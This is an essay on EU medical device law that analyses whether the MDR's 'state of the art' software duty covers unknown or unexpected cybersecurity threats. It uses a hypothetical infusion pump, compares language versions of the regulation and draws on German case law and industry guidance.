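# Does the "state of the art" duty in EU medical device software law exclude unknown and unexpected threats?

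## What EU law requires of medical device software

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, covers the software inside devices such as infusion pumps and scanners. It also treats stand-alone software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It does not cover a spreadsheet on a hospital computer or a fitness app. Every device must meet the safety and performance requirements in Annex I before sale. One of these is that software follow "the state of the art", a phrase the MDR does not define.

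The gap matters most for threats that nobody in the industry has noticed or feels responsible for stopping. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja argued in 2022 that the duty excludes such threats. They read the state of the art as the minimum a manufacturer must do to comply, which requires nothing beyond what its industry knows and what others expect of it. Others read the duty as requiring more than common practice, or find a wider duty in the MDR's rules on risk management.

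If an attacker tampers with a patient's pump, the answer affects whether the manufacturer broke the law by selling a pump vulnerable to that attack. Manufacturers also need the answer to decide how much to spend looking for unreported weaknesses. A regulator who wants to act against a device after a novel attack has to name a requirement that the device fails.

### How a device reaches the market

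The manufacturer does most of the work of showing that a device complies. It assigns the device to a risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest), runs a quality system and a risk management system, and compiles technical documentation to show that the device meets Annex I. For most class I devices, no outsider checks this work before sale. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to take part (Shi, 2022, *"State-of-the-art" in new EU medical device regulations*). This is an independent organisation designated to judge whether the documentation shows compliance. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the device, and member states generally may not obstruct its sale.

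Much medical software now needs that outside check. A new classification rule has put a large share of it in class IIa or higher since 26 May 2021, when the MDR began to apply, according to *Règlement européen 2017/745 relatif aux dispositifs médicaux*, a guidance page from the French medicines regulator, ANSM.

Annex I mostly sets goals and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. The EU adopted this division of labour in 1985 as the "New Approach", and the MDR keeps its basics while tightening many requirements, according to ANSM's *Points marquants du règlement DM*. European standards bodies write the standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the authorities must presume that a device that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Harmonised standards are voluntary,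 but a manufacturer who doesn't follow one must prove conformity by other means.

The presumption covers only the requirements that a cited standard covers, and for software that coverage was limited. In a master's thesis in drug regulatory affairs at the University of Bonn, Shi exam­ined EN ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management, which the Commission cited in May 2022. It gives a presumption for part of section 4 of Annex I, but none for section 1 or for sections 10 to 23, which include the software clause, section 17.2. By that month, according to Shi's list, the Commission had cited sixteen different standards under the MDR. Twelve of them concern sterilisation, the reprocessing of devices or biological testing, and none is a standard for developing software. So a manufacturer had to argue that its software met the state of the art, and a notified body had to judge that argument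 without a cited software development standard to compare it with.

Even where a harmonised standard exists, it may lag behind the state of the art. Notified bodies raised this at a June 2020 meeting of the standards subgroup of the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' authorities. The Commission replied, in minutes that Shi quotes, that a notified body cannot insist on a particular version of a standard, though it must check that the manufacturer's solution satisfies the law. The manufacturer may choose between an older harmonised version, which carries the presumption of conformity, and a newer one that would represent the state of the art. It is slightly odd that a manufacturer can apparently rely on the presumption while following a standard that, by the Commission's account, may no longer represent the state of the art.

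After selling a device, manufacturers must monitor it in use and report incidents. The European Parliament and Council also require the contract between a manufacturer and a notified body to let the notified body suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate it has issued.

### Regulation and liability

Annex I is a condition of sale, which public authorities and notified bodies enforce, but suspending a certificate does not compensate a patient who has already been harmed. In the recitals to the MDR, the European Parliament and Council noted that people can claim compensation for damage from a defective device under other EU law and national law. They also considered it appropriate to require manufacturers to keep enough financial cover for their potential liability under Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 product liability directive.

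A regulator can therefore act against a pump that has not injured anyone. A court hearing a patient's claim must instead decide whether the pump was defective or whether its manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, and a certificate is not enough by itself to settle either question.

The MDR links a breach of its rules to liability in one place. A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. If the manufacturer has not met its general obligations under the MDR, the representative becomes liable for defective devices jointly with the manufacturer and the importer. In other cases, the effect of a breach on a claim depends on liability law, which has its own tests for what a manufacturer should have known.

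### The software clause

Annex I carries the title European Parliament and Council's *General Safety and Performance Requirements* (2017) in full legal citation, and section 17.2 applies both to software inside a device and to software that is a device. Manufacturers must ensure that it is "developed and manufactured in accordance with the state of the art". In doing so they must take account of four sets of principles:

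- the development life cycle, meaning the planned stages from specification to maintenance;
- risk management, which here expressly includes information security;
- verification, or checking that the software matches its specification;
- validation, or checking that it serves its intended use.

The duty in section 17.2 covers how software is developed and manufactured. It does not require manufacturers to guarantee that no attacker will ever succeed. Section 17.2 does not contain terms such as "known", "foreseeable" or "customary", although other parts of Annex I do use such terms, as in the duty to minimise "known and foreseeable risks". Any limit section 17.2 places on unknown threats must therefore come from the words "state of the art" or the principles listed after them.

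The clause succeeds an older one in Directive 93/42/EEC, which governed most devices before the MDR. That directive originally had no state of the art requirement for software. Shi compared its successive versions and found the requirement only after Directive 2007/47/EC added it as section 12.1a of Annex I. The 2007 clause required manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art. The MDR clause extends the standard to development and manufacture, and adds information security to the list of principles. A manufacturer who wrote insecure code but tested it well would therefore have had an easier argument under the old clause.

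Legislators may have left "state of the art" open on purpose. Shi quotes a Norwegian lawyer, Sverre Sandvik, who gives two reasons why statutes contain such phrases: the legislator failed to agree on precise rules, or it wanted flexible ones. Shi favours the second explanation for the MDR, which refers to the state of the art in twelve places. The old directive, in its 2007 form, did so in three sections. In a 2002 report on how European legislation refers to standards, G. Leibrock objected that such a clause leaves manufacturers unable to tell which standard corresponds to the state of the art. Shi answers that regulators now have other tools for filling in the detail, such as common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), but concedes that their effectiveness is still in question.

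### "State of the art" and "generally acknowledged state of the art"

Section 17.2 of Annex I omits the words "generally acknowledged", which appear before "state of the art" in sections 1 and 4. Section 1 requires the risks of a device to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". Section 4 applies the same phrase to the measures manufacturers use to control risk.

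If the omission changes the meaning, a software developer might have to use a technique that research has established but most of the industry has not yet accepted. Otherwise, the developer can wait until the technique is generally accepted. ISO/IEC Guide 63, an international guide for writers of device standards, treats the two phrases as synonyms, but Shi will not assume that they mean the same thing in the MDR without an official explanation.

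The sections also differ in how they tie manufacturers' duties to the state of the art. Sections 1 and 4 require manufacturers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, while section 17.2 uses the stricter wording and requires them to act in accordance with the state of the art. The French text keeps this contrast, with *compte tenu de* in sections 1 and 4 and *conformément à* in section 17.2. The contrast is less clear in the German text, where section 1 makes the generally acknowledged state of the art the basis of the whole judgement (*zugrunde zu legen*).

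The EU published the MDR in 24 languages, all of equal legal authority, so an argument based only on the English version is weak. Shi compared five of these versions. The German and French wordings below match the adopted texts, and the Italian and Spanish come from Shi.

| Language | Section 17.2, on software | Sections 1 and 4, on risk |
|---|---|---|
| English | state of the art | generally acknowledged state of the art |
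| German | *Stand der Technik* (state of technology) | *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik* (generally recognised state of technology) |
| French | *état de l'art* | *état de l'art généralement admis* (generally accepted state of the art) |
| Italian | *stato dell'arte* | *stato dell'arte generalmente riconosciuto* (generally recognised state of the art) |
| Spanish | *el estado actual de la técnica* (the current state of technology) | *el estado de la técnica generalmente reconocido* (the generally recognised state of technology) |

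All five versions keep the longer phrase in sections 1 and 4 and omit the qualifier from section 17.2, so a slip in the English drafting is unlikely. The MDR may have inherited both wordings from the old directive, which already contained the longer phrase when drafters added a software clause in different words in 2007. But the legislators rewrote the software clause in 2017 and could have aligned it then.

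The translations are less helpful on how new the state of the art must be. The Spanish text has "current" in section 17.2, which may mean only up to date. The German translators wrote "newest state of technology" in Article 106, on the expert panels' contribution to international standards, where the English has only "state of the art", but they did not use that phrase in section 17.2. They also avoided "state of science and technology", which refers to a stricter standard in German law. Both choices are evidence against reading section 17.2 as requiring the very latest research, but the evidence is weak because Shi could not tell whether the differences between languages were intentional.

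No official body has settled the question in the materials Shi gathered. At the June 2020 meeting, the Commission confirmed that the generally acknowledged state of the art "is not a legally defined concept". Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could give a reading that binds national courts, and Shi's 78 references include no judgment of that court. The wording discussed above dates from 2017. The EU has amended the MDR since then, and EUR-Lex, its law database, lists a consolidated version of 19 July 2026. The European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (16 December 2025) would amend the MDR again, and its annex includes changes to Annex I.

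### A networked infusion pump and four grades of threat

An imaginary pump makes the disagreement easier to follow. It stands at a hospital bedside and delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Over the hospital's wireless network it downloads a file of dose limits for each drug and sends back a log of what it has delivered. An attacker who changes the rate or the limits could kill the patient. On the day the manufacturer sells the pump, it faces four threats, each a grade further from common knowledge:

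1. A published flaw. The pump contains an old version of another company's communications software. A public database describes a vulnerability in that version, meaning a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a corrected version is available.
2. An undiscovered flaw of a familiar kind. The manufacturer's own code for reading the dose-limit file has a buffer overflow: it copies in more data than the reserved memory can hold, so that a specially made file can get the pump to run an attacker's commands. Nobody has found this particular flaw, but programmers have known the type for decades.
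3. A kind of attack known only from research. Someone nearby aims a radio signal at the sensor that measures flow. The reading is now false, and the pump's software, working exactly as its programmers intended, changes the rate. Suppose that university laboratories have demonstrated this on other sensors and that no pump manufacturer tests for it.
4. A kind of attack nobody has conceived. Only hindsight can supply an example. Suppose that ten years after the sale, physicists discover a property of the pump's memory chips that no engineer had ever connected with security, and that an attacker can use it to alter the stored dose limits without sending the pump any message.

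"Unknown" and "unexpected" mean different things in this list. The buffer overflow is unknown, but any competent programmer would expect code of that sort to contain one sooner or later, and there are ordinary methods for finding it. The radio attack is known to anyone who reads the research, but a pump manufacturer that follows its competitors would not expect it. Security specialists use the term "zero-day" for any vulnerability that the manufacturer does not know of, or has had no time to fix, when an attacker exploits it. The term covers both the overflow and the attack through the memory chips, so it does not distinguish unknown threats from unexpected ones.

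The grades also depend on the date. Once a researcher publishes the buffer overflow, it is a published flaw in every pump already in use, including those sold before the manufacturer could have read about it.

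## The view that the duty ends with what the industry knows and expects

*Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) gives the narrowest reading of section 17.2. On this reading, the pump's manufacturer has no duty under that section to guard against the attack through the memory chips, and perhaps none to guard against the radio attack.

The question is a side issue in the 2022 paper, which is about who pays, under EU and Danish law, when an attacker whom nobody can identify injures a patient through a surgical robot. Section 17.2 is one paragraph long, and the sentence that limits the duty cites no authority. Ludvigsen (2023) wrote again about device security, including future solutions, in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Regulation*. The best support for the 2022 reading comes from documents that the paper does not cite.

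### The argument from section 17.2

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja begin with five things an attacker might do to a robot: alter its instructions, take over its controls, reprogram it, copy a surgeon's technique by recording the commands, or falsify the images and sensor readings the surgeon sees. They add software vulnerabilities, which make the other attacks possible, as a sixth category.

They then match the terms of section 17.2 to this list. They equate the state of the art with regular updates and maintenance, which should find and remove vulnerabilities. Information security should stop attackers from altering instructions or hijacking controls, and perhaps from stealing technique. Verification should catch reprogramming and falsified readings, and validation should confirm that the security is adequate. On this account, section 17.2 covers every kind of attack they list.

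The matching is generous, because verification means checking software against its specification, and it is hard to see how that alone would catch someone who reprograms a robot in a hospital two years after the sale. Still, the matching shows that they regard section 17.2 as a broad duty. The limit they then describe is on how much a manufacturer must do, whatever the kind of attack.

They argue that the state of the art requires only what the term covers, so a manufacturer need not do anything that "the industry does not know or what is not expected of it". A threat can therefore fall outside the duty either because the industry does not know of it or because manufacturers are not expected to address it. "Expected" here refers to what others count on manufacturers to do, which may differ from the threats that manufacturers foresee. The one example in their argument is attacks by nation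 states, which they exclude because of the "immense power" of such attackers. The industry knows that states attack computer systems, so these attacks can be excluded only because manufacturers are not expected to address them.

This view leaves open who sets the expectations. If other manufacturers set them, the duty amounts to keeping up with competitors, but if notified bodies do, it may be much more demanding.

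They also see a parallel with the "current knowledge" of an industry in product liability, where a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. They expect the two standards to overlap in practice. The liability defence depends on what the entire industry knew, not on what one company knew. If the parallel holds, a pump manufacturer's duty under section 17.2 isn't reduced because it has never heard of buffer overflows.

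This limit is a plausible reading of the words "state of the art", because an art in this sense is a body of skill that people already have. Nobody can develop software in accordance with a technique that nobody has invented, and a legislator who wanted protection against every possible attack could have required it. The argument is almost true by definition for the attack through the memory chips, but it is weaker where somebody has the knowledge and the device industry has not taken it up.

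### The definition that ISO and the regulators share

A definition that favours this reading was widely used by 2022. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that includes the EU, published it in 2018, adapting it from a general guide to standardisation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC included the same definition in their Guide 63 in 2019, and it appears in the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) quotes all three texts in its *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024).

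The state of the art is defined as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note adds that it embodies what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology and medicine" and does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution.

Most of this supports Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's view. Because the definition refers to a given time, nobody should judge a pump sold in 2026 by what physicists discover in 2036. A single laboratory result is not yet a consolidated finding. A manufacturer may also decline to use a better technique that few engineers use, provided the one it chooses counts as good practice.

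The notified bodies describe the standard similarly. Team-NB (2026), a European association that represents 44 of them, wrote in an open letter that the state of the art is "by no means a vague or imprecise benchmark". The association argues that it rests on consolidated insights from science, technology and practical considerations. This view deserves some weight because its members have to apply the phrase to actual devices.

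However, the definition does not fit this reading exactly. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja use the industry's own knowledge as the measure, but the definition includes the findings of science, which can be well established before anyone in the device industry has read about them. The note about accepted good practice brings the definition closer to their reading, but it doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

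### How standards and notified bodies fix the level in practice

The committees that write standards and the notified bodies that assess manufacturers largely decide what counts as good practice for device software.

According to the MDCG, a harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies for this field. Their technical committees draft the text with national and international experts and other interested parties, usually in parallel with ISO or IEC. Consultants working for the Commission check the draft against EU law and the request at three stages. The standards bodies add an annex that shows which legal requirements each clause covers. After publication, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, with or without restrictions.

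EU law names consensus as one of the founding principles of standardisation. A threat that one laboratory has demonstrated, or a defence that one company uses, will rarely win the broad agreement needed to enter a standard. Standards therefore tend to record what the industry already accepts.

Notified bodies reinforce this view. They may not impose a particular standard, but the MDR requires them to consider the available harmonised standards, guidance and best practice documents, even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. A manufacturer that departs from these documents may need a deeper risk assessment to justify its own solution, while one that follows the newest standard has much less to explain. The Commission encouraged this in May 2019, when it told the MDCG's standards subgroup that the latest editions of standards should count as state of the art whether or not the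 Official Journal cites them.

The history of one standard shows how slow formal standardisation can be. The IEC's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2021), known as IEC 81001-5-1, covers security activities over the life of health software. IEC members began voting on the final draft on 10 September 2021, and the standard was published on 16 December. The European version is dated 11 February 2022.

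In October of that year, Team-NB's position paper *Cyber Security* (2022) already called it "a state of the art standard". The notified bodies expected the Commission to harmonise it "in the near future" and urged manufacturers to adopt it as soon as feasible. More than two years later, the European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) listed it among the standards the Commission had requested for the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics. In February 2026, Team-NB was still proposing it as a basis for harmonisation.

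The Commission cited another batch of standards in June 2026. The title of that decision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026), lists subjects such as biological evaluation, transfusion equipment and prosthetics, but not software security. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), a notice from the industry's trade association, does not include software security among its topics either. It puts the total number of references under the MDR at 65 by July. So IEC 81001-5-1 very probably still gave no presumption of conformity in the summer of 2026, four and a half years after it was published.

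The text has barely changed in that time. The IEC published the three-page *Interpretation Sheet 1* (2025) in December 2025, and a second edition is in preparation, according to the IEC project record. But the stability date, until which the committee plans to leave the current edition unchanged, has moved from 2026, on an earlier version of the IEC page, to 2028. The standard might therefore not name a class of attack that became familiar in 2022 until 2028 or later.

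The situation of IEC 81001-5-1 is common. By October 2024, the European Commission had cited 26 standards under the MDR, or 9% of those it had requested, according to its *Standardisation state of play* (2024). EN 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment such as the pump, dates from 2006, but the Commission cited it under the MDR only on 17 June 2026. According to Elektroniknet's *Gordischer Knoten gelöst?*, developers and manufacturers had waited years for this.

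Casus Consulting's *Why European harmonized standards are stuck* attributes some of the delay to a dispute over public access to standards. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that citizens should have access to certain harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission then granted access to some ISO and IEC standards too, and the two organisations went to court. The Commission has since cited more of their standards, but in *New 18 EU MDR IVDR harmonized standards UK designated standards*, Casus Consulting could not tell whether the sides had reached an agreement or the Commission had decided not to wait for the judgment.

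A dispute about copyright does not show what security engineers know. If the minimum duty depended on which standards the Official Journal cites, manufacturers would have had no software security standard to meet for most of the MDR's life, which nobody seems to believe. The notified bodies treated IEC 81001-5-1 as state of the art within ten months of its publication. DQS's *IEC 81001-5-1*, a certification company's advice to manufacturers, likewise calls the standard critical for compliance even before formal harmonisation. So in practice the minimum follows what professionals expect, and it can rise much faster than the list of cited standards.

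### Certainty, equal treatment and feasibility

The policy argument for this reading is that it must be possible to judge compliance when a device is sold. A manufacturer has to declare that its pump complies before anyone uses it, and a notified body has to decide whether to certify it. Neither can do so honestly if compliance depends on facts nobody will learn for ten years. Without some limit, each newly discovered kind of attack would show that devices already on the market had been unlawful from the start, even if their manufacturers had done everything anyone knew how to do.

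A second reason for this view is equal treatment. According to *EU moves to align Notified Bodies’ practices under the MDR and IVDR*, a report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notified bodies' certification practices diverged significantly and led to uneven treatment of manufacturers, with small companies particularly affected. The Commission adopted common rules in May 2026. If each notified body could also decide which speculative attacks a device must withstand, two manufacturers of nearly identical pumps might face very different demands.

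Cybersecurity experts are also scarce. Team-NB noted the shortage in 2022 and expected it to continue. In their 2026 letter, the notified bodies argued that a harmonised standard would make compliance more feasible, especially for small and medium-sized companies. They feared that rigid security rules in the MDR itself would reduce the supply of innovative devices without making them more secure. They also thought that no private company could match the resources of a hostile state, which is close to Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's reason for excluding state attackers.

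These reasons support a limit that manufacturers can identify in advance, but they give less support for setting that limit at what the industry already knows. A manufacturer and all its competitors can look up the same published research before they sell a pump. Feasibility may justify ignoring an attack that is very expensive to prevent, but some attacks demonstrated in research are cheap to prevent.

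Team-NB also value the state of the art because they see cybersecurity as a never-ending competition between defenders and attackers, a view that fits poorly with a fixed minimum. They conclude that cybersecurity can never be "a compliance exercise of simply fulfilling requirements" and want manufacturers to treat it as a process. A company that worked through a list of known attacks and then stopped would not be doing that, even if the list had been complete when it started.

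### The legal weight of the definition

The MDR does not adopt the ISO definition. The MDCG treats it as useful to consider but not legally binding, and the MDCG's own guidance isn't binding either.

The definition in EN ISO 14971 does not govern section 17.2 simply because both use the same words. The standard is about risk management, and section 17.2 is a separate clause about software. A defender of the reading could reply that the standard is more than a private text, because the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, and the Commission has cited EN ISO 14971. But the presumption of conformity that comes with the citation does not extend to section 17.2.

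The MDR's definitions also take precedence over those in the European edition wherever the two differ, according to *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, a notice from BSI, the British standards body. The MDR does not define the state of the art, so it does not displace the standard's definition, but that does not make the standard's definition the legal meaning. A court could adopt it as sensible evidence of how the profession uses the phrase, and I would not be surprised if one did, but it would be free to choose another.

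The MDCG's more reassuring remarks also concern different wording. The MDCG stresses in its guidance that "taking into account" the state of the art, the weaker phrase used in sections 1 and 4 of Annex I, is different from complying with it. A manufacturer can't satisfy section 17.2 by considering the state of the art and then doing something less.

A manufacturer also cannot treat the newest standard as the whole of its duty. The MDCG warns that following an uncited standard does not automatically establish compliance with the MDR. It also draws on the *Orona* case of September 2023, in which the EU's General Court confirmed that manufacturers may choose equivalent alternatives to a harmonised standard. In the MDCG's summary, harmonised standards represent the state of the art, but whether a particular standard is conclusive depends on its contents and clarity. A standard that omitted a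 well-known danger would be poor evidence that manufacturers could ignore that danger.

### The four threats to the pump

Under any version of this reading, the duty covers the published flaw, because a correction is available and Ludvigsen and Nagaraja equate the state of the art with regular updates.

The duty does not cover the attack through the memory chips, because no engineer knew of the danger at the time of sale and nobody could have expected a manufacturer to test for it. The manufacturer would still have to take precautions that good practice required for other reasons. If competent engineers would have made the pump check its stored dose limits for corruption, the manufacturer had to include that check, whatever later caused the corruption. The exclusion applies only to section 17.2. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja themselves read the MDR's quality management duty as requiring manufacturers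 to imagine all types of safety failure, including those that attackers cause.

The wording of the limit matters most for the buffer overflow, because nobody knows of this particular flaw. If that excused the manufacturer, as a literal reader might conclude, section 17.2 would require little more than repairing flaws that other people had published. Its references to information security and verification would also lose most of their point, since engineers test software largely to find faults they don't yet know about.

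Ludvigsen and Nagaraja are very unlikely to intend that result. They expect manufacturers to identify vulnerabilities regularly, and their discussion of liability describes zero-day attacks as "not unforeseeable", because there is always some chance of one. They would reserve the liability defence for extraordinary attacks, such as future ones that use quantum computing. Liability involves a different legal test, so this doesn't strictly contradict their limit on section 17.2. But they expect the two tests to overlap, and it would be odd to call an attack foreseeable under one test and beyond the industry's knowledge under the other.

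On the more plausible version of their reading, whether the duty covers a flaw depends on whether the industry knows how to look for flaws of that kind. The notified bodies have fairly concrete expectations about how to look. In 2022, Team-NB recommended that manufacturers use systematic threat modelling, which means working through a design to identify how someone could attack each part of it, with lists of known threats used only to support that work. It also recommended penetration tests at suitable intervals throughout the device's life, in which skilled testers who are independent of the developers try to break into it.

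A manufacturer that never tested the code for reading dose-limit files would therefore breach section 17.2, even though nobody had found the overflow. A manufacturer that tested the code competently and missed the flaw would have complied, because the duty is to search adequately, and missing a flaw does not prove that the search was inadequate.

The radio attack is harder to classify. If "the industry" means pump manufacturers, and none of them has read the research, the attack is unknown and the duty excludes it, but the attack is known if the industry includes the security specialists whom those manufacturers employ or could employ. The ISO definition doesn't settle whether the duty covers the attack, because several laboratory demonstrations might amount to a consolidated finding of science without having produced any accepted good practice.

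The parallel with product liability favours counting research as part of what the industry knows. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja remark that a manufacturer relying on the liability defence may have to hope that the claimant overlooks new or extraordinary research. This implies that research counts as knowledge under that defence, and if the standards overlap, it should also count under section 17.2. Only the limit to what the industry expects could then exclude the radio attack, on the ground that no pump manufacturer tests for it and nobody asks them to. That would let an industry keep a documented danger outside its legal duty by collectively not testing for it. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja do not discuss this consequence.

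Even if the duty covers only expected threats, it may not exclude radio attacks entirely. Falsified sensor readings are on their own list of attacks that section 17.2 should cover. A manufacturer that followed Team-NB's advice on threat modelling would have to consider what happens if someone falsifies the flow reading, whether or not it had heard of radio attacks. It is less clear how much the manufacturer would then have to do, particularly if the only known defence came from the same laboratories and no competitor had adopted it.

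## The view that the duty runs ahead of common industry practice

A pump manufacturer that looks only at its competitors has no reason to defend against the radio attack, because none of them defends against it. German technology law, however, distinguishes the techniques that most practitioners accept from the most effective ones available, and reserves the term "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) for the most effective ones. If section 17.2 uses the phrase in that sense, the manufacturer has to consider every defence it could buy or build, whether or not its competitors use it.

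### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

The distinction comes from a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities licensed the first stage of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in north-western Germany, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The judges explained that legislators who regulate a changing technology may choose among three undefined standards, each more demanding than the one before:

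| Level | What an authority or court has to establish | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What the majority of practising engineers think | The rules lag behind technical development |
| State of the art | Which advanced techniques work, even without general recognition | The facts are harder to find and assess |
| State of science and technology | What the latest research shows | Authorities must keep up with science itself |

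Technical standards are the usual evidence of the generally accepted rules. German lawyers presume that a national (DIN) standard records those rules, but this presumption is rebuttable. The courts are wary of relying too much on standards. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, cites a 1998 judgment in which the Federal Supreme Court said that DIN standards may reflect accepted good practice or lag behind it.

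Counting opinions isn't enough to establish the state of the art. Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI (not the British standards body), quotes the explanation that accompanied the country's IT Security Act. That explanation describes the state of the art as advanced processes whose practical suitability appears assured. Standards are evidence of that suitability, and so are comparable techniques that someone has already used successfully. A court may therefore have to decide which side is right when engineers disagree.

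Under the strictest of the three standards, a licensing authority must consider the latest research even if no product yet uses it. But the Constitutional Court held that an authority could license a fast breeder reactor even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, and it attributed the remaining uncertainty to "the nature of human knowledge". So even this standard did not require protection against dangers that nobody could know about, and section 17.2 can hardly require more if it sits one level lower.

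### From nuclear law to IT security

Schmitz (2022), in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, argues that the same three levels work for EU law on IT security. Her main reason is that the Constitutional Court described the levels without tying them to nuclear power, so they can be used to classify any technique. She examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2016 directive on the security of essential services (the NIS Directive) and the EU's telecoms code, which all require organisations to consider the state of the art but don't define it. She names the MDR as another law that doesn't define the phrase, but she does not apply the test to devices.

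In her view, the standard is objective and depends on what is generally available on the market, regardless of what one company can afford or has the staff to run. She infers this from the GDPR and the NIS Directive, which treat cost and the state of the art as separate factors. A small clinic may be entitled to choose a cheaper measure because the best one would be out of proportion to its risks, but that does not make the cheaper measure state of the art.

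This inference fits devices imperfectly, because section 17.2 does not mention cost. Perhaps cost is no excuse under that section, which would be severe for a manufacturer facing a slight improvement at ten times the price. Otherwise, cost has to be considered under the general EU principle of proportionality, the risk management principles that section 17.2 lists, or the meaning of "state of the art" itself. The laws Schmitz examined also use softer verbs than section 17.2, such as "take into account". The device rule therefore looks stricter than those laws on both cost and wording.

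Her argument also bears on who sets the level. German operators of critical infrastructure may propose security standards for their own sector, which the BSI then approves. Schmitz points out that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already consider best practice, which need not be the state of the art. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's limit has no obvious safeguard against this.

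### From the laboratory to general acceptance

The German IT security association TeleTrusT has turned the three levels into a working method. In its guideline, prepared with the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) define the state of the art as the best-performing security measure available on the market for achieving the law's security objective. A measure begins in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and passes into the generally accepted rules as more organisations adopt it and standards describe it. Experts may eventually lose confidence in it, after which nobody should use it.

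The association's experts place a measure on this path by answering set questions about how far specialists recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level, and the experts must give reasons for their answers. The average score determines the measure's position on a chart.

Post-quantum cryptography illustrates these stages well. It consists of encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current methods. The imaginary pump might use such a signature to check that a dose-limit file comes from the hospital.

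Post-quantum cryptography spent years in research. In August 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, completed its first three standards for it. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the standards as a concrete and accessible alternative to the vulnerable methods and argues that they are redefining the legal benchmark for the state of the art. Yet UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (April 2025), a consultancy's slides on the guideline, placed post-quantum cryptography just short of the state of the art. The slides placed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, within the state of the art.

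Acceptance of post-quantum cryptography has grown since then. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, reports expert advice to protect particularly sensitive data first and to combine old and new methods. It also cites an EU roadmap under which critical infrastructure should migrate by 2030. On 2 December 2026, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible.

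A pump manufacturer would struggle to say exactly when the measure became state of the art. Bartels and colleagues consider a measure's market entry relatively easy to identify and its later passage into accepted rules rather difficult. For this measure, even market entry is unclear. However, UNINET labelled its placement of the measure a constructed example, so the placement is weak evidence of what experts thought in 2025.

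The guideline's criteria also conflict for new measures. A measure becomes state of the art on reaching the market, but one criterion for evaluating a product is that it must have been tested successfully in practice, which a newly launched product cannot meet. There is good reason to require such testing. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) warns that new quantum-proof defences may be open to conventional attacks, and cites an attack published that year on one such scheme, SIDH. A manufacturer that had adopted SIDH early would have made its pump less secure. The more sensible version of this view requires some evidence that a measure works in practice, but does not require most of the industry to have adopted it.

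The current edition of the guideline was published in June 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's bulletin. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that it was available in German, English and Dutch by October. CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a trade newsletter, reports that the new edition still rates each measure by expert recognition and proof in practice. Clyde & Co say it now covers protection against the poisoning of AI models, and they expect German authorities and courts to rely on it when they judge security under the GDPR.

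The guideline would carry less weight in a dispute about a pump. It is not binding, and it was written to help companies apply the German IT Security Act and the GDPR, not the MDR. Many of the people who wrote it work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in a high standard, while manufacturers have an interest in a low one. CyberCompare notes that some of the recommended measures go far beyond what cyber insurers usually require.

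### The missing words in section 17.2

The textual argument for applying the middle level to devices starts from the Kalkar decision, in which general recognition separates the accepted rules from the state of the art. Sections 1 and 4 of Annex I contain the words "generally acknowledged", but section 17.2 omits them in all five language versions that Shi compared. If the words have a purpose in sections 1 and 4, their absence from section 17.2 should also have an effect. The natural reading is that software must follow the most effective available techniques even before the profession as a whole has accepted them.

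The 2016 edition of the "Blue Guide", the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, gives this view some support. According to KAN, it assumes that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". If that phrase describes the level recorded in standards, "state of the art" alone could mean something more advanced.

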